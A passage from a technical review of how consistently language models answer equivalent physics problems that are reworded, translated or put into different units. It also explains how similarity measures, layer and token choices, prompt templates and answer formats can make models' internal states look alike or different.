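The families that change units are the closest to this report's question, because their four prompts describe the same physics. One family states a power as 200 W, 0.2 kW, 200 J/s or 200,000 mW and asks for the power in watts. Qwen's log-probability for "200 W" fell most on the 0.2 kW version, by 13.55 nats, which makes that answer more than 700,000 times less probable. Taken at face value, this would mean that Qwen barely represents the two powers as equal.

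Mishra and colleagues suggest instead that the model splits its probability between the standard form of the answer and the form in the prompt. Suppose a model gives "200 W" a probability of 1 when the prompt uses watts, but gives "200 W" and "0.2 kW" a probability of one half each when the prompt uses kilowatts. The total probability of the correct power is still 1, but the log-probability of "200 W" has fallen by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is enough to label the family sensitive. Adding the probabilities of all correct forms before taking the logarithm would remove this effect.

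An even split can't explain a drop of 13.55 nats, which requires the model to put nearly all its probability on other text. The base prompt is also easier, since the model can copy "200 W" from it, whereas the kilowatt version requires a conversion. And because the question asks for watts, a strict marker could reject "0.2 kW" even though it is the same power. The measure thus combines knowledge of the physics, ability to convert units, and choice of format.

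Only five of these unit families were in the main experiment, and all five were sensitive. The researchers built ten more after training the probe, and eight of those were sensitive, so the large drops are probably not peculiar to the first five. These drops seem to have a different cause from the ones produced by distracting numbers. Knocking out the four heads recovered less than 35% of the drop in four of the five unit families tested. The DeepSeek model was stable on 36 of the 53 families where a number in the answer's unit had affected Qwen, but it was sensitive on all five unit families.

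### Paraphrases and translations

Paraphrases and translations can't have a certificate of this kind, and averages over them can be misleading. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. But on up to 23% of the questions, the original answer and the majority answer across paraphrases were graded differently. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so these rates don't describe current leading models, but any test that reports only averages could hide the same cancellation.

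Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, tested models on 1,000 physics questions, each in both English and Chinese. OpenAI's o3 scored 58.7% in English and 59.1% in Chinese, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.5% in English and 57.4% in Chinese. The widest gaps were in smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 27.5% in English and 17.9% in Chinese.

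The near-equal totals for o3 don't show that it answered the same questions correctly in both languages. In principle, it could have answered as few as 17.8% of the questions correctly in both. The true overlap is surely much higher, since an easy question tends to be easy in either language. The translations may also account for some of the differences. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), which concerns a widely used test of Newtonian mechanics, argues that only a physics expert who knows both languages can fully validate a translation.

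### How stable the leading models are

For the card-sorting exercise in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, to sort 60 questions from two of his final exams by how similar their solutions were. It produced 18 categories, such as "Momentum & collisions" and "Circuits". Kortemeyer judged that the categories reflected methods of solution and were not what a novice would produce.

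This was one informal run, with one set of questions and one judge. The prompt asked the model to sort the questions by solution, and many of the categories resemble textbook chapters. A program that sorted by vocabulary might also group the circuit questions, because they contain words such as "resistor" and "capacitor". The exercise would be more informative if the questions varied wording and physical principle independently, as Henry Veldhuis's cards did. The run shows that a leading model could produce sensible physics categories, but not how it arrived at them.

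Newer models make so few mistakes on standard physics questions that rewording has little room to change their results. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks for faulty questions and marking. On one of them, PHYBench, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the corrections. The original marking program had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Atta-Duncan found the same problem with scientific notation.

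High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. If a model scores 95% on each of two wordings of a test, at most 10% of its answers can switch between right and wrong. But a model's answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time, so its success varied on eight problems. A test of rewording therefore needs repeated runs of the original question to separate the effect of wording from the variation between runs.

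*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SciARP, the closest recent test to a study of reworded physics. SciARP turns 620 problems in physics and other subjects into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and introduces 13 kinds of disturbance, including changes of unit and equivalent technical terms. Across eight models, those that were more accurate on the undisturbed tasks were not always more robust. However, SciARP groups unit changes with missing conditions, which can alter the physics, and its most damaging group of disturbances included suggestions of unsuitable methods. Its overall results are therefore better evidence of how models handle bad information during a long task than of whether they recognise equivalent descriptions.

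The comparison is cleaner in mathematics, where *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested 18 models on rewritten problems. Renaming the variables lowered their scores only slightly, but deeper rewrites reduced o3's score from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.4% to 63.5%. These models are no longer the best, and the study didn't test physics.

The best current models are therefore probably very stable on clear, self-contained physics questions when only the units, symbols or phrasing change. The evidence for this is mainly their high accuracy and repeatability, because these 2026 results don't directly compare the leading models' answers to exactly equivalent physics questions. Their stability over long tasks is much less certain.

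### Why stable answers can come from different states

Even perfectly stable answers and confidence would not determine a model's internal states. If a model always picks the most probable token, its answer stays the same as long as that token remains the most probable. In Qwen2.5-7B, a state is a list of 3,584 numbers, and a vast range of such lists can make "36" the most probable token. In the kinetic-energy problem, for example, identical final states for the four floor areas would have produced identical probabilities, so the change of 1.03 nats proves that the states differed.

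A model can also reach the same answer by different calculations. For the carpenter's boards, it could convert 330 cm to 3.3 m and then multiply by 11, or multiply first and convert 3,630 cm at the end. Both routes give 36.3 m, but the intermediate quantities differ, and the model's internal states probably do too. Reply lengths in Atta-Duncan's results are a sign of such differences. Mistral's typical reply was 12 tokens long for the standard wording and 109 tokens when the numbers were fractions, though it got most problems right either way.

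A model's answer can change even when its internal states for the two wordings are close together. If it gives one answer a probability of 50.1% and another 49.9%, a tiny change in its state can make the second answer more likely.

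## How the similarity of internal states is measured

Because a model's answers don't determine its internal states, researchers have to compare the states directly. They choose a layer, a token position or an average over positions, a measure of similarity, and a baseline set of text pairs. Any of these choices can change the result, so a similarity of 0.92 means little to a reader who doesn't know all four.

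### Which layer and which tokens

The measured similarity between paraphrases depends heavily on the layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short English sentences and a paraphrase of each. Its similarity score is 0 if two sets of internal states have unrelated neighbours, and 1 if each sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both sets. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and the score fell clearly only at the last layer. Sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", scored high at every layer.

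The best layer also varies between models. In the much smaller Gemma3-12b, the paraphrase score rose earlier and then dipped. Researchers often try every layer and report the highest score, but the highest of many scores tends to be high even when there is no real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by using random numbers in place of the states of two models. The highest score over all pairs of layers was greater for imaginary models with 128 layers than for ones with two. They correct for this by shuffling which items belong together, repeating the whole search on the shuffled data many times, and comparing the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle.

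Every token has its own state, so comparing sentences requires choosing one token from each or combining several. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the states of the last three tokens, paraphrases scored higher than when they joined the three states end to end. They attribute this to word order, which differs between paraphrases and which averaging partly discards. For sentences with the same grammar, averaging lowered the scores, which stayed above 0.4, while joined states scored above 0.7 at every layer. In informal tests, the last token alone gave similar patterns but a weaker signal.

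Averaging internal states over a sentence's tokens can discard word order, which is risky in physics. "The hot steel heats the cold water" and "The hot water heats the cold steel" contain the same words, but the heat flows in opposite directions. Most current models use word order only through attention, so before the first layer the average is identical for both sentences. Later layers can separate the two sentences, but averaging over all the tokens may dilute the difference.

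### A worked example with four rails

Take the four rail descriptions suggested earlier, of a free rail that lengthens and a clamped one that comes under stress, each in textbook words and in everyday words. All four descriptions sit inside the same prompt template. Suppose that each state is a sum of three parts:

state = T + V + M

T comes from the template and has length 10, V from the vocabulary with length 3, and M from the mechanism with length 1. These three parts of the state are at right angles to each other. The V parts for the two vocabularies are also at right angles, as are the M parts for the two mechanisms. Real states aren't this simple, but the arithmetic shows how a similarity score can mislead.

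The squared length of each state is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110. Two differently worded descriptions of the free rail share T and M, so their cosine similarity is (100 + 1)/110, or 0.918. Descriptions of the free and clamped rails in the same words share T and V, so their cosine similarity is (100 + 9)/110, or 0.991.

The pair with different physics scores higher, though either score alone would look like strong evidence of equivalence. Two descriptions that share neither words nor mechanism still score 0.909. Without the template, descriptions of the same mechanism in different words score only 0.1, while descriptions of different mechanisms in the same words score 0.9.

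With real states, nobody knows T in advance. The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average of all the states from each one before computing the cosine. This removes whatever the states have in common:

| Pair | Shared template | Template removed | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, different words | 0.918 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Different mechanism, same words | 0.991 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
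| Different mechanism, different words | 0.909 | 0 | −1 |

Centring spreads the scores out and makes it clear that vocabulary affects them most. Some scores are negative because, with only four states, some states have to lie on opposite sides of the average. The negative values don't mean that the model treats textbook and everyday language as opposites.

The share of variance measures this dominance. To calculate vocabulary's share, we average the states for each vocabulary, find the mean squared distance of those averages from the overall average, and divide it by the mean squared distance of the individual states from the overall average. The result here is 4.5/5, so vocabulary accounts for 90% of the variance and mechanism for the other 10%. The template accounts for none because it never changes.

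The silhouette score measures how well a chosen grouping fits the distances between states. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the grouping is the average of s over all states. A score near 1 means tight groups that are far apart, and a negative score means states tend to be closer to another group than to their own. In the rail example, grouping by vocabulary scores 0.68 and grouping by mechanism scores −0.31.

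### Recovering the mechanism with a crossed design

The conclusion also depends on the comparison pairs. The internal states for the two descriptions of the free rail are slightly more similar, by 0.009, than those for pairs that share neither words nor mechanism, which suggests that the states represent the mechanism. They are less similar, by 0.073, than those for pairs that share their words, which suggests that the states mostly represent vocabulary. Both conclusions are correct, and a study that used only one kind of comparison would miss one of them.

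The rail example has a crossed design, because each mechanism appears in each vocabulary. This makes it possible to isolate the mechanism by subtracting the clamped rail from the free one within each vocabulary:

textbook: (T + V₁ + M₁) − (T + V₁ + M₂) = M₁ − M₂

everyday: (T + V₂ + M₁) − (T + V₂ + M₂) = M₁ − M₂

Subtracting the clamped-rail state from the free-rail state within each vocabulary cancels the template and the vocabulary. The cosine between the two differences is 1, even though the mechanism contributes less than 1% of each state's squared length. If the free rail appeared only in textbook words and the clamped rail only in everyday words, the difference would be V₁ − V₂ + M₁ − M₂, where V is the vocabulary component and M the mechanism component. Vocabulary would then make up 90% of the difference's squared length, and no similarity measure could separate vocabulary from mechanism.

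The perfect score depends on the assumption that the parts add. If a model represented clamping along one direction for textbook language and another for everyday language, the cosine between the differences could be near 0 even though the model would distinguish the two rails in both kinds of language. Shared words can also produce a high score. If both versions of the second rail contain the word "clamped", that word contributes to both differences, and the score may reflect the word rather than the stress.

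Acevedo and colleagues tried a similar separation on real states. They estimated the contribution of grammar by averaging the states of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that the unrelated meanings would roughly cancel. They estimated the contribution of meaning by averaging the states of the sentence's translations into six languages. To remove either contribution from a state x, they subtracted the part of x that points along the average c:

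x − (x · c / c · c) c

At the best layer, a classifier identified a sentence's grammatical pattern 85% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 10% after they removed the grammar average, while removing the meaning average made no difference. They also checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three states with the highest cosine similarity. This fell from 85% to 66% without the meaning average and rose to 90% without the grammar average. Removing the grammar therefore made paraphrases slightly easier to find, as removing the vocabulary would in the rail example.

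However, removing the grammar average made paraphrases less similar on the neighbour-based score, especially in the central layers. Grammar and meaning are therefore not neatly at right angles in DeepSeek-V3, and whether grammar seems to hide the meaning or carry some of it depends on the measure. Together, the two averages explained at most about 40% of the squared length of the states in the central layers, so most of each state remains unexplained.

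### Comparing arrangements instead of single pairs

Some measures test whether two sets of states have the same arrangement, without comparing any textbook state directly with an everyday state. The two sets might come from 100 textbook descriptions and the 100 matching everyday descriptions.

Nearest-neighbour agreement is the simplest of these. For each description, researchers find the k closest states within the textbook set and the k closest within the everyday set. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. If the sets are unrelated, the expected score is k/(n − 1) for n descriptions, or about 0.10 with 10 neighbours and 100 descriptions.

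Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the pairs in each set. After centring each set, researchers compute the dot product of every pair of textbook states, which gives a table K, and the same for the everyday states, which gives a table L. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treating each as one long list:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Neighbour agreement and CKA both ignore any shift that is the same for every state in a set. If everyday vocabulary added the same vector to every state, the textbook and everyday sets could be far apart and still have perfect neighbour agreement and a CKA of 1. The measures can therefore detect a shared arrangement of mechanisms, but a high score doesn't mean that a textbook state is close to its everyday counterpart.

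CKA is unreliable on small test sets. Gröger and colleagues show that its chance level rises with the ratio of the number of dimensions, d, to the number of items, n. For sets of independent random numbers, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n). With 100 descriptions and the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 0.97, so two unrelated sets would look almost identical. The states of a real model vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but a raw CKA score from a small physics set is still nearly uninterpretable.

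To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one set 200 times and find a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.98 with a threshold of 0.975 becomes 0.2. If the data contains groups, the states must be shuffled only within each group. Suppose half of the matched pairs use one template and half use another. Shuffling all the states together would pair some from different templates, and the real pairs would then score above chance just because their states share a template.

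The correction changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. After calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that models also agree on relations across the whole set, and that this agreement weakens under measures that require a closer match in actual distances. On either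 account, the order of similarities is more reliable than their exact sizes.

In representational similarity analysis, researchers first make a table, called a design matrix, of the similarity that a hypothesis predicts for every pair of internal states. They then measure the actual similarities and correlate the two tables. They often use Spearman's correlation, which replaces every value with its rank and so uses only the order of the similarities.

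The four rails form six pairs. The table for the mechanism hypothesis has a 1 for the two pairs that share a mechanism and a 0 for the rest, and the table for the vocabulary hypothesis does the same for the two pairs that share their words. The rank correlation with the measured similarities is 0.87 for vocabulary and exactly 0 for mechanism, but the partial correlation for mechanism, which holds the vocabulary table constant, is exactly 1. Without the partial correlation, a researcher might conclude that the states don't represent the mechanism at all. Real data would be noisier, but the example shows why a test of physical equivalence needs a table for word overlap as well as one for mechanism.

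### Shared meaning and separate formats

Two studies of real models seem to disagree about whether internal states with the same content are similar. Wu and colleagues interpret the middle-layer similarity between translations, described earlier, as evidence of a shared space that they call a semantic hub. They also found weaker similarity between images and their captions, and between sounds and their labels. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal states for different formats of the same problem are almost completely separate.

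Yang and colleagues generated 100 logic circuits with 12 to 16 gates and wrote each one in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean expressions, a hardware description, a connection matrix and nested lists. Every problem had the same kind of question: how many outputs change if one particular input flips? They averaged the states of Qwen3-32B over the tokens and measured how strongly the results grouped by format:

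| Layer | Silhouette by format | Variance between formats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 97.8% |
| 32 | 0.943 | 95.0% |
| 64 (last) | 0.931 | 96.8% |

Yang and colleagues sampled two other layers, 16 and 48, and neither measure fell below 0.82 at either one. They argue that a model with a format-independent representation of a circuit would place equivalent problems close together, and that Qwen3-32B never does.

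The choice of layer explains little of the disagreement. Format still accounts for 95.0% of the variance at layer 32, halfway through the network, where a semantic hub should be easiest to see. The share not explained by format rises from 2.2% at layer 0 to 5.0% at layer 32, then falls to 3.2% at the last layer. A hub would produce this kind of rise and fall, but the changes here are very small.

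Layer 0 holds the tokens' starting lists of numbers, before any attention step, so an average at this layer reflects only which tokens a prompt contains and how often. Words such as "wire" and "ENDMODULE" are enough to identify the hardware format. The 97.8% at layer 0 is therefore in effect a lexical control, and the 96.8% at the last layer is hardly different.

How the states are pooled across tokens probably matters more than which layer they come from. Wu and colleagues used the state at one token. They added "This represents" to each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent to each Chinese one, so every sentence in a language ended in the same words. Yang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in each prompt, and the prompts ranged from about 250 tokens for the Boolean expressions to nearly 2,000 for the matrices. Their example prompts begin by naming the format, and most of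 the remaining tokens are the same for any two circuits in that format, so the average is bound to reflect the format much more than the circuit. The example prompts all end with the same query, so the state at the last token might separate the formats less, but Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The tasks also differ: Wu and colleagues used newswire sentences on many subjects, while the circuits were all random networks of similar size. Each factor's share of variance depends on how widely that factor varies in the test set, so fifteen drastically different formats and one narrow kind of content will produce a large share for format in almost any model. Qwen3-32B also wrote more than 1,000 tokens on average before answering, so it may work out what a circuit does mainly while it writes. This would fit the BlocksWorld result described earlier, in which the states for renamed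 actions became similar only over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

The formats may also not be equivalent. The Boolean format leaves out the intermediate gates, so it determines the answer but not the circuit. Accuracy ranged from 100% for that format to 12.5% for a step-by-step signal trace. Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5-chat both scored 21.25% on each of two other formats, the partial truth table and the list of constraints. These identical scores raise the suspicion that the two formats lack information needed to solve the problem, although two different models could easily find the same formats difficult.

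Most of the apparent conflict comes from the studies using different measures. Wu and colleagues tested whether matching pairs are closer than non-matching pairs, and counted any reliable gap as a success. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the total variance comes from format. Either result can be large whether or not the other is. If the four rails also came in two templates, the template would account for 91% of the variance, vocabulary for 8% and mechanism for 1%, but the crossed design would still recover the mechanism perfectly.

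The same could be true of the circuits. If the 3.2% of variance within formats at the last layer identified each circuit in the same way in every format, matching circuits would have a centred cosine about 0.03 higher than non-matching ones. That gap is small but would count as a hub under Wu and colleagues' test. If the 3.2% were specific to each format, the gap would be zero. The published totals would be the same in either case. Yang and colleagues have every circuit in every format, so they could settle this by subtracting each format's average from its 100 states and checking whether the same circuits match. Their current result is good evidence that format dominates an averaged state, but weak evidence that the model has no shared representation of a circuit.

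The test used as evidence for the hub doesn't separate meaning from topic. A random Chinese sentence usually differs from an English one in both, so a model that represented only the topic could pass. Wu and colleagues had a stricter comparison for arithmetic. They found that "5+3" was closer to "five plus three" than to other sums, but they point out that a simple average of word representations could achieve this, since those for "5" and "five" start out similar. Sums with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were also closer than sums with different values. This could still come from the expected answer, or from sums with equal values tending to contain numbers of similar size. Computer code is the closest of their materials to a circuit format, but they couldn't easily find matching English and Python texts, so they examined code with the logit lens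 instead of measuring similarity directly.

### When the same words swap roles

The best test of whether states capture more than topic is to keep a sentence's words and change who does what to whom. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) used this test in a comparison with human brain activity, reported in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and includes the role-swapped version "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Other versions add details or replace a word. Thirty people read all the sentences in a brain scanner, most of them four times.

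The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the similarities between sentences in each model with the similarities in brain activity, rather than with similarities predicted by a hypothesis. The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, of which 918 are within a set and therefore share many words. The researchers averaged the results of five transformer models and compared the average with the results of two simpler systems. One averages the representations of the words and ignores their order. The other, a hybrid, uses GPT-4 to sort the words by role, such as agent or location, and compares the sentences role by role. The researchers computed partial rank correlations that held sentence length constant.

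Across all pairs, the transformers and the word average matched the brain data almost equally well; their correlations differed by only 0.001. Most of these pairs come from different sets, so words alone can tell them apart. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* had already attributed most of the resemblance between language models and brain responses to the content of the words.

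Within the sets, the results were very different:

| System | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer states | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Words sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

In the transformers, similarities were about as high for role-swapped sentences as for sentences that differed only in a detail, whereas the brain responses to swapped sentences were relatively dissimilar. Using a different layer didn't fix this. In Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, only layers 2 and 3 had slightly positive correlations, and the early layers seemed to reflect sentence length and visual form.

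The comparison with the brain is less conclusive than it looks, because even the best correlation is small. Within the sets, the brain data also had almost no correlation with the similarity ratings that 502 other people gave the sentences, so brain activity is a questionable standard for what a sentence means. The transformers matched those ratings almost as well as the system built around roles did, although OpenAI's embedding model, one of the five, still rated swapped sentences as more similar than people did. Murphy (2026) cautions more generally in *No country for old linguists* that a match between model and brain can narrow down hypotheses about how either works but can't identify the mechanism.

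A model may understand the roles even when its states separate them poorly. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ratings within the sets, higher than any of the methods based on states. GPT-4 is an old model, and its internal states were not available for comparison, but the result suggests that information about roles can be easy for a model to use even if it contributes little to an overall similarity score. In the rail example, likewise, the mechanism barely affects the raw cosine but is fully recoverable.

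Researchers could apply the same method to the steel and the water in a physics test set. A study that averaged over all its pairs, including ones about pendulums and circuits, could report a high correlation between the similarity of internal states and physical equivalence even if the states barely reflected which object was losing heat.

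## How prompt scaffolding and answer formats can make states look alike

Many studies represent a whole prompt by the model's internal state at the last token. The model also computes its next token from that state, so the state depends on how the reply should begin as well as on what the prompt describes. Prompts that share a template, or that call for the same answer, such as a letter, a number or "yes", can therefore have similar last-token states even when they describe different physics.

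Researchers showed in 2023 that spacing and separators in a prompt could change a model's accuracy. More recent experiments examine how templates and answer formats affect a model's internal states.

### How last-token states converge

Suppose every prompt in a test ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Before the first layer, the state at "(" is the same in every prompt. Much of the earlier text is template, so much of what attention then adds to that state is similar too. In the last layers, the state has to produce a high score for one letter, and the physics affects the state mainly by changing which letter that is.

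The softmax step makes this more precise. If h is the final state, and o_A and o_B are the rows of the output matrix O for the letters "A" and "B", then

log [p(A) / p(B)] = (o_A − o_B) · h

If a model gives "A" a probability of 99% and "B" 1%, the natural log of their ratio is about 4.6, whether the question is about rails or pendulums. This log ratio equals the dot product of the model's final state with the difference between the output vectors for "A" and "B" (ignoring any bias terms). It therefore fixes the state along only one direction out of thousands, so two prompts with the same answer can still have quite different states. But each additional token whose probability matches adds another condition. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 150,000 token probabilities depend on a final state of 3,584 numbers, so two prompts that matched on all of them would have practically identical final states.

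Numerical answers, like letter answers, can make states look alike. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the heated rail's 2.4 mm and the weak acid's pH of 2.9 both begin with the token "2".

The physics problems with irrelevant details show signs of this. A probe on Qwen's states did about as well as a classifier based on the entropy of the model's output. Mishra and colleagues suggest from this that the layer-18 state at the last token already contains much of the coming output distribution, though their sample is too small to confirm it. The probe had also apparently learned to recognise templates, since its most confident mistakes were on problems that shared a template with sensitive problems but had no number close to the answer.

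Shared content is usually easier to find in the middle layers. *TokDrift* (2025) compared states before and after changes to code that preserved its meaning, such as different naming or spacing. The similarity at the last token of the changed text started near 0, rose in the middle layers and fell at the output layer. The final drop is consistent with the last layers predicting the next token, which may differ between the two versions.

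### Two rails with the same letter

Suppose a multiple-choice question is about a heated free rail and has the options "(A) It gets longer" and "(B) It comes under stress". A second is about a clamped rail and lists the same options in the opposite order. The correct answer to both is "A", although the mechanisms differ. A third question is about the free rail again but has no options and ends with "The rail becomes", so the next token should be "longer".

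As in the example with four rails, suppose that the state is a sum of parts at right angles, here for the format, the reply and the mechanism. Let their squared lengths be 60, 30 and 10, which are invented values, so that every state has a squared length of 100. The cosine similarity of two states is then the total squared length of the parts they share, divided by 100:

| Pair of questions | Shared parts | Cosine |
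|---|---|---|
| Free and clamped rails, multiple choice, both "A" | Format and reply | 0.9 |
| Free rail, multiple choice, "A" and then "B" after swapping the options | Format and mechanism | 0.7 |
| Free and clamped rails, multiple choice, "A" and "B" | Format | 0.6 |
| Free rail, multiple choice and free text | Mechanism | 0.1 |

Each state contains a mechanism part that is the same in every format and different for the two rails. A researcher who saw only the first and last rows would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model fails to distinguish the two mechanisms or to recognise the free rail in another format.

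Real models also seem to represent which option they choose separately from its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 four-option school science questions. They read the states just after the last option and over "Answer: (". They then reassigned the letters without moving the options, so the third option might be labeled "A". Just after the options, the middle-layer states still indicated the chosen option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the late-layer states indicated the new letter instead of the position.

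Comparing late-layer states at the last token may mostly compare the answer letters. Reading the states just after the options avoids this, but the position of the correct option can then cause the same problem. The states for two rail questions might look alike only because the correct option comes third in both.

States can also look alike because they come from correct options. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the states at the end of each option to predict whether the model would choose it. When they applied the probe to a simple colour-copying task, it perfectly separated right options from wrong ones in the middle and late layers. A signal that works for both school science and colours would probably also make a correct option about expansion look like a correct option about friction.

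### When the invariant representation doesn't drive the answer

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether models represent a relation the same way across formats. The study used seven relations between words (opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals). Each relation came in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. Each prompt gave several worked examples, such as "hot" paired with "cold", followed by a new word to complete. There were 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. The researchers ran them on four open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

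They then built two kinds of vector, each by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token. For function vectors, they chose the heads with the largest effect on the answer. They disrupted the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold", and replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The head's effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer y:

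effect = p(y | output replaced) − p(y)

The concept vectors came from attention heads chosen by representational similarity analysis. These were the heads whose similarities between prompts best matched a table that grouped the prompts by relation, regardless of format.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors clustered by format. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though their prompts covered different relations, while the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for a single relation were nearly orthogonal. The concept vectors clustered mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a type of format.

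Function vectors still clustered by format when Opiełka and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts that required the chosen word instead of a letter, so the answer letters don't fully explain the clustering. Choosing from a list may require different processing from producing a word. Within the multiple-choice format, however, three of the heads that mattered in every format clustered by relation. Function vectors therefore contain information about the relation, but in a form that depends on the format.

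The two methods selected largely different heads. None of the top five heads appeared on both lists in any of the four models, and at most four of the top 20 did. The lists overlapped more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of the top 100 heads were on both lists, compared with about 10 expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads.

The clustering of concept vectors is not independent evidence of invariance, because the researchers chose the heads for exactly that property. A better test is whether the vectors have consistent effects on new prompts. The researchers wrote prompts that mixed three examples of English opposites with two of English-to-French translation, then gave a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". They then added vectors taken from prompts about opposites in each format:

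| Source of the vector | Largest gain with function vector | Largest gain with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple-choice English | "(", 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

"Su" is the start of a French opposite, probably "sucré", and the bracket begins a multiple-choice answer. The function vector carried its source format into a prompt where it made no sense, while the concept vector favoured "sweet" every time. The researchers had used prompts about opposites to set the number of heads and the strength of the intervention, so this example shows the method under favourable conditions. Concept vectors were also more consistent than function vectors for the other relations and models, although function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched.

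Concept vectors also seem to represent the relation independently of language. In a version with Spanish opposites and Spanish-to-English translation, vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish opposite. But they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they may strengthen a relation that is already present but not introduce it.

A model can therefore have an invariant representation but rely mainly on others to answer. If the same were true of physics, a study could find very similar states for the free rail in every format even though the model used other, format-dependent states to answer. Conversely, a study that looked only at the states used to answer could miss the shared representation.

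Nearly perpendicular vectors can still share usable information. In Llama 3.1 70B, copying the most effective head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. Copying in the other direction added only 2 points. The most effective heads again included some function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of vector, but the test favours heads that can restore a missing relation, which concept vectors do badly.

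These are relations between words, not physical laws. Even the causal pairs, such as "storm" and "flood", include no quantities, conditions or equations. Earlier experiments also give reason to be cautious about extending the result. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found concept vectors for opposites and categories in Llama 3.1, but no invariant representation of "previous" or "next". The states for those tasks reflected familiar lists, such as weekdays, or depended on whether the items were letters or words. A law about which way a quantity changes may be more like "next" than "opposite", although nobody has shown this.

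The 2025 experiments also showed that a concept vector could match the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly. Multiple-choice prompts about opposites and categories had similar function vectors. Two rail questions that involve different mechanisms might also have similar function vectors.

### Cue words that change the states without solving the problem

The opening words of a reply can also move internal states towards a particular kind of text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In Olmo-3-7B, starting the reply with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. The model had learned to associate "Okay" with reasoning, since the word opened 83% of the artificial reasoning texts in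 a later stage of its training.

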